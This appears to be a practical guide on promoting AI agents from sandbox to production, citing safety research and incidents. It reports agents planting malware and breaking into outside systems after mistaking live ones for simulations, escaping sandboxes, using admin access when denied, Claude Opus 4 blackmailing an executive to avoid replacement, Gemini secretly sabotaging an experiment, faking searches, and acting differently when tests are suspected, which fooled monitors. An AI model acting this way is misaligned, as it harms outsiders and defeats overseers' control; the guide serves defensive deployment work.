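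METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents and is also reviewing AISI's. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published findings on them. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a related subject, but it is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, not on an investigation of the incidents.

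### Newer models in a replica

Anthropic tested whether its newer models would do the same by building a simulated version of the exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. It counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action by a model, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
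|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |

The newer models did better, but the replica is a flawed test of whether a model can recognise a live system, because nothing in it was live. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so some of those runs may reflect accurate detection of the simulation rather than poor judgement about a real system. However, Mythos 5 had been just as willing to call an environment simulated when it wasn't, so a correct guess in a replica doesn't show that a model can tell the difference. The rates are also probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the AI system running the test was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

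The models ranked in much the same order in AISI's own simulated tests. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios several times each and found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, though it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers can't say how much of the newer Anthropic models' improvement is real, because those models more often suspected they were being tested.

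Anthropic ran a test that is more relevant to a team with a coding agent. It gave models software, data and operations tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. An agent can try to leave its environment without being told to attack anything, and a task it can't complete inside that environment may be enough to prompt it.

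### Briefing an agent about its environment

The most basic practical rule these experiments support is that an agent's instructions should tell the truth about where the agent is. A sentence such as "this is only a test, so nothing you do can affect customers" gives the agent a reason to take any live system it meets for a simulation. In the shop agent's case, the sentence would have been false while the staging server held a live mail key. The team should write the briefing from the inventory of what the agent can reach, and say so if it doesn't know whether a path leads to a live system.

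The briefing should also list the systems the agent may change, by identifier as well as name, and rule out everything else. Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of a similar name. A list of forbidden systems is less useful, because it can't include third parties nobody has thought of. In a few answers, Mythos 5 even cited the maintainer's absence from AISI's list of exclusions as evidence that the maintainer was simulated.

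Since three of the four models went astray after they had lost their target or got stuck, the agent also needs permission to fail. The shop's briefing might read:

> You may change your container and the staging database stg-4, which holds real customers' addresses. Every other system you can reach is live and out of scope, even if it seems to be part of the task. If you can't finish within these limits, stop and report what got in the way. That counts as a good result.

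The agent will have read these limits hundreds of steps before it does anything risky, so the team should repeat them close to each action. The tool that runs the agent's commands could restate the target and the permitted systems just before the agent decides on any call that changes something. If the shop agent makes 500 such calls a month and each reminder is 30 words long, the model reads an extra 15,000 words a month, which is a small expense. Too many reminders might lose their effect, though Anthropic did not test that.

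The limits also need to remain in the agent's context after compaction, the step in which software replaces a long record with a summary. In AISI's incident, the summary referred to real people as "personas", so the model's mistake became part of its notes. The team should have the software reinsert its original briefing, word for word, after every summary.

Instructions still cannot be relied on to keep an agent within bounds. Mythos 5 carried on in 10% of continuations with the reminder directly in front of it, and in three of the 25 runs that included a note forbidding the attack. The environment label must therefore come from an identity check, not from the agent's own judgment of where it is.

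The agent's own estimate is a poor guide even when it sounds cautious. Suppose the shop agent wants to delete a table and puts the chance that the database is live at 2%. A destructive error in production costs the shop $8,000, so going ahead has an expected cost of

0.02 × $8,000 = $160,

while asking a colleague to check costs a few minutes. And the 2% may be far too low, as it was for Mythos 5.

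Software that monitors the agent needs the same independence. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it also read the model's reasoning and treated the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning did not help with the research model, whose actions alone gave the monitor too little information. A team could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person review any action flagged in either run.

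## Deciding when an agent may move from sandbox to production

Teams usually decide whether an agent may work in production by looking at its record of good behaviour in a sandbox or in staging. Such a record shows that one version of the agent made no errors that anyone noticed on the tasks it received in that environment. The agent may not behave as well in production, either because the live system differs from the test system or because the agent suspected a test and behaved differently during it.

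*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison of results in production. Zhao and colleagues argue that claims about an agent should not extend beyond the most demanding setting in which it has been evaluated.

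### How staging differs from production

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends testing complete workflows in a staging environment that mirrors production, because failures cost far less to fix there. Staging can rarely match production exactly, and it usually differs in its data, load, integrations and permissions.

Invented data lacks the odd records that build up over years, such as two customers who share an email address. An agent that looks customers up by email address may work in staging and change the wrong account in production. The shop avoids this by loading a copy of its live database every night, but the copy contains real customers' addresses, which the team has to protect.

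Staging also has less traffic than production, where customers place orders while the agent works and requests time out when the system is busy. Even a copy of live data can miss the effects of load. If the shop makes its copy at 4 a.m., the copy may contain no orders waiting for a bank to confirm payment, although dozens may be waiting at noon. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that passing offline tests does not imply safe behaviour under production load.

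Integrations with outside companies are hard to copy in staging. A test payment key moves no money and a test inbox accepts every message, so tests there won't show what the agent does when a bank rejects a refund or a customer writes back to complain.

Differences in permissions between staging and production are easy to overlook. Teams often give an agent wide permissions in staging, so it is never refused access there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model, describes a simulated task in which a user asked the model to create fake users in a staging workspace. When the model was denied access through the normal route, it used an administrative connection to add them directly to the database. A team should give the agent the same permissions in staging that it will have in production, and include some tasks that those permissions don't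 allow.

Seemingly minor differences between testing and live use can spoil a forecast of how a model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and compared the results with its behaviour in live use. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

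Most of Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting errors came from differences between the test and live systems, not from changes in what users asked. If the systems had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They think they have since fixed the main cause. But they were forecasting single chat replies, and an agent's task can involve hundreds of calls to outside systems, so a faithful test of an agent is probably much harder to build.

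### Why realistic tests are more dangerous

A team can make staging more realistic by connecting it to the real payment provider and mail server, but each connection adds a way for the agent's mistakes to do harm. Williams and colleagues write that rebuilding the outside world exactly may be infeasible, while letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. An agent's class is the highest class of any system it can reach, so an agent in staging with live connections is a production agent.

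Simulating the outside world is a partial solution. In a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had a second model invent the responses to an agent's tool calls. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from a pair, one real and one simulated. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the simulator also had the record of the original run, the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. Few teams have records on that scale, but a shop could save its payment provider's real responses, including rejections, and replay them in staging.

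Anthropic had to make its tests safer after its models reached real companies from exercises it had believed were isolated. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while it added more layers.

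Anthropic built a classifier that monitors in real time for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and used unreleased models to look for ways out so that it could close them. A review of recent internal tests found no model that had broken through the sandbox to outside resources, but it did find that models had made use of misconfigurations in some sandboxes.

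Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt these rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and stops and reports if it succeeds.
- Testers confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't.
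- The prompt states limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor that knows the permitted scope checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and ends any run that goes outside it.

Any team can adopt the rule about wording, since it needs no extra resources. The instruction stays correct even if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, which would make the claim false.

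Some tests are less realistic without internet access, because much live work depends on it. When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs access, Anthropic says it will work with the outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop runs in which the model goes outside its declared scope.

### When the agent suspects a test

Even a perfect copy of production gives misleading results if the agent behaves differently under test. In 2025, Anthropic measured this difference in Claude Opus 4. While managing email at a fictional company, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic ran the scenario 500 times, telling the model to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

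| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not reported |

The model behaved much better when it said it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the better behaviour, because Anthropic did not assign the beliefs at random. Whatever led the model to call a scenario real may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic also cautioned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

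Those rates describe an old model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it also describes new failures in models from several companies. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI laboratory and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it said it might be in an evaluation, and in four of the other eight. Suspecting a test didn't prevent the sabotage, though 20 runs are too few to show whether it made sabotage more or less likely.

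*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other studies and reports that models often behave more safely when they say they are being tested. But in experiments that altered this awareness directly, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Suspecting a test can also make an agent more reckless, as it did when Anthropic's models mistook live systems for simulations. A team therefore can't adjust staging results by assuming that every agent will be somewhat less careful in production.

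Models have become good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like in about 76% to 89% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The study measured how well models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they think about tests unprompted or act on their judgement.

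Standard tests are especially easy for a model to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each type of standard test as evaluations, compared with only 5.38% of live conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. When they built tests from real conversations, it labelled only 5.12% as evaluations, so a team can make tests much harder to recognise by using real tasks.

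A team can also search an agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such remarks appear in safety tests and in live traffic, and treats a much higher rate in the tests as a sign that the tests are unrealistic. But the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that an agent can't tell a test from real use. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers, internal activity differed between test prompts and deployment prompts, regardless of what the models wrote.

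GPT-6 Astra's remarks about being tested make a good result harder to interpret. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools, GPT-6 Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The improvement remained when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. That is reassuring, but leaving out those tasks can't account for suspicions the models didn't write down. In separate tests by the safety lab Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

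*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes an agent's suspicion that it is being tested when it comes from the task from the same suspicion when it comes from the environment. If a strange request would make the agent suspicious in production too, a test containing that request still represents live use. A customer called "Test User 1" makes a test less representative, because the agent will meet that cue only in staging.

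Removing every such cue would mean removing the environment labels too, since they tell the agent where it is. It is safer to keep the labels and later compare the staging record with the agent's behaviour when it has read-only access to live data. If the agent attempted no forbidden writes in 300 staging runs but six in 300 read-only runs on live data, either it behaves differently in staging or staging lacked whatever prompted the attempts. In both cases, the staging record was too favourable. The read-only role blocks all six writes, so the team learns this without losing any data.

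### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the shop agent completes 300 independent runs in staging, each a whole task from start to finish, without a destructive error. The true error rate p could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record of this length would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%. At that rate, 2,000 live runs would produce about 20 destructive errors on average, costing $160,000 at $8,000 each, and an unlucky shop could see 25 or more. The agent's true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to show it.

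| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Average errors in 2,000 live runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 97 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

One destructive error in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The team also can't keep adjusting the agent and retesting it until a version passes. A version with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs, so if the team tried 20 such versions, at least one would probably pass by luck.

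The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the team ran 30 different tasks ten times each, and the agent nearly always handles a given task the same way, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 30 would. The bound for 30 clean runs is 9.5%, or about 190 errors in 2,000.

The runs must also resemble live use, because the bound applies only to the mixture of tasks and conditions that the agent met in the test. Suppose the agent's job is to clear out failed orders, and 5% of live runs involve an order that is still waiting for a bank's confirmation. If the agent mistakes 40% of these for failures and deletes them, 2,000 live runs will produce

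2,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 40

destructive errors, twice as many as the bound seemed to allow. The 4 a.m. copy contains no waiting orders, so the agent could complete 6,000 clean runs in staging and still make this mistake. Test recognition has the same effect. If the agent is careful only because it suspects a test, the 300 runs measure an error rate that won't apply in production.

### Six steps from sandbox to production

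An agent's record in staging is not enough to decide whether it may move to production, so a team should extend its access in small steps and gather new evidence at each one. Published schemes differ in detail but follow a similar order. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), for example, moves from replaying known failures, through sandboxed and read-only tests, to a small controlled release. The shop might use the six steps below. The numbers are examples, and a team with more at stake should set them higher.

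| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to start | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Anything inside a disposable container | Attempts to reach other systems from the container all fail | An attempt to escape ends the test |
| Staging | Change a copy of the live system | It completes routine tasks and handles a set of known failures correctly | It acts outside its declared targets, or the team finds an open path to production |
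| Read-only production | Read live data | 300 varied staging runs with no destructive error | It tries to write, or looks for other credentials |
| Proposed changes | Write changes for a person to run | Its findings and reasons hold up in 50 live cases | A proposal would have destroyed data or changed the wrong system |
| Limited writes | Make one kind of change, under a cap | 200 proposals in a row without a serious correction, and a successful practice restore | Any destructive error, or a failed attempt to undo a change |
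| Wider writes | Make more changes, or one new kind | Results under the cap at least as good as the staff's, including side effects | Errors, reversals or corrections by staff become more frequent |

At the read-only step, staff should check the agent's reasons as well as its answers. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of faults in online services, where accuracy reached 76.0% for identifying the faulty service but only 20.7% for identifying the complete set of causes. An agent that names the right service for the wrong reason may propose a repair that doesn't work. Staff also can't see at this step how the agent handles the consequences of its own changes, because it doesn't make any.

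Many organisations may have good reason to stop at the read-only step or the next one. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for assessing agents in large companies, recommends that most organisations begin with agents that retrieve information or prepare actions for a person to approve.

For the first live writes, Zhao and colleagues recommend an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists several things a trial can limit, including the share of requests the agent handles, the customers it affects, the tools it can use and the number of calls it can make. These limits protect the shop even if the staging record was misleading. For example, if refunds are capped at $200 a day, a 30-day trial can't pay out more than $6,000 in mistaken refunds.

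Before giving the agent wider write access, the team should compare results with and without it, including how quickly faults are repaired and how many customers complain. If staff keep using the agent, that shows they find it convenient, but not that it improves these results.

### Sending an agent back

A promotion applies only to the version and conditions the team tested. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) ties each piece of evidence to one revision of the software, so a good result does not count for the next revision. Zhao and colleagues would revoke a promotion whenever the evidence, the agent's tools or its operating conditions change materially.

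Upgrading to a model that is better overall might still increase the risk for some teams. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but more flags for searching for credentials. Those searches could be a greater risk for a team with forgotten tokens on its machines, as PocketOS had.

Repeating all six steps after every update would be slow, and a provider may replace its model before the agent has finished them. A faster option is to rerun the saved staging tasks automatically, return the agent to read-only access for a week or two, and then repeat the trial of limited writes. The saved tasks should include every past failure, so that an update can't bring back an old mistake unnoticed.

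The response should also match the severity of the problem. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) distinguishes removing a new version immediately, returning it to sandbox or read-only testing, and restricting it to less risky environments. A destructive error calls for immediate removal, while a gradual rise in corrections by staff may justify only having the agent go back to proposing changes instead of making them. These steps don't undo harm already done to people outside the company, so the team also needs a plan for refunds, apologies and restoring data.

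An agent can be at different steps on different systems. Under the settings described earlier, the shop agent can make limited writes to the payment account, but it only proposes changes to the live order database and drafts emails for approval. A good record with refunds does not justify letting it delete orders.

Suppose the agent has completed its 300 clean staging runs and its read-only cases, and now writes scripts to clear failed orders from the live database. A staff member reviewing the first 60 scripts finds one that would delete an order still waiting for a bank's confirmation. Nobody runs the script, so the customer loses nothing. The team sends the agent back to staging, makes an extra copy of the database at noon so that staging contains waiting orders, and resets the count of clean runs to zero.
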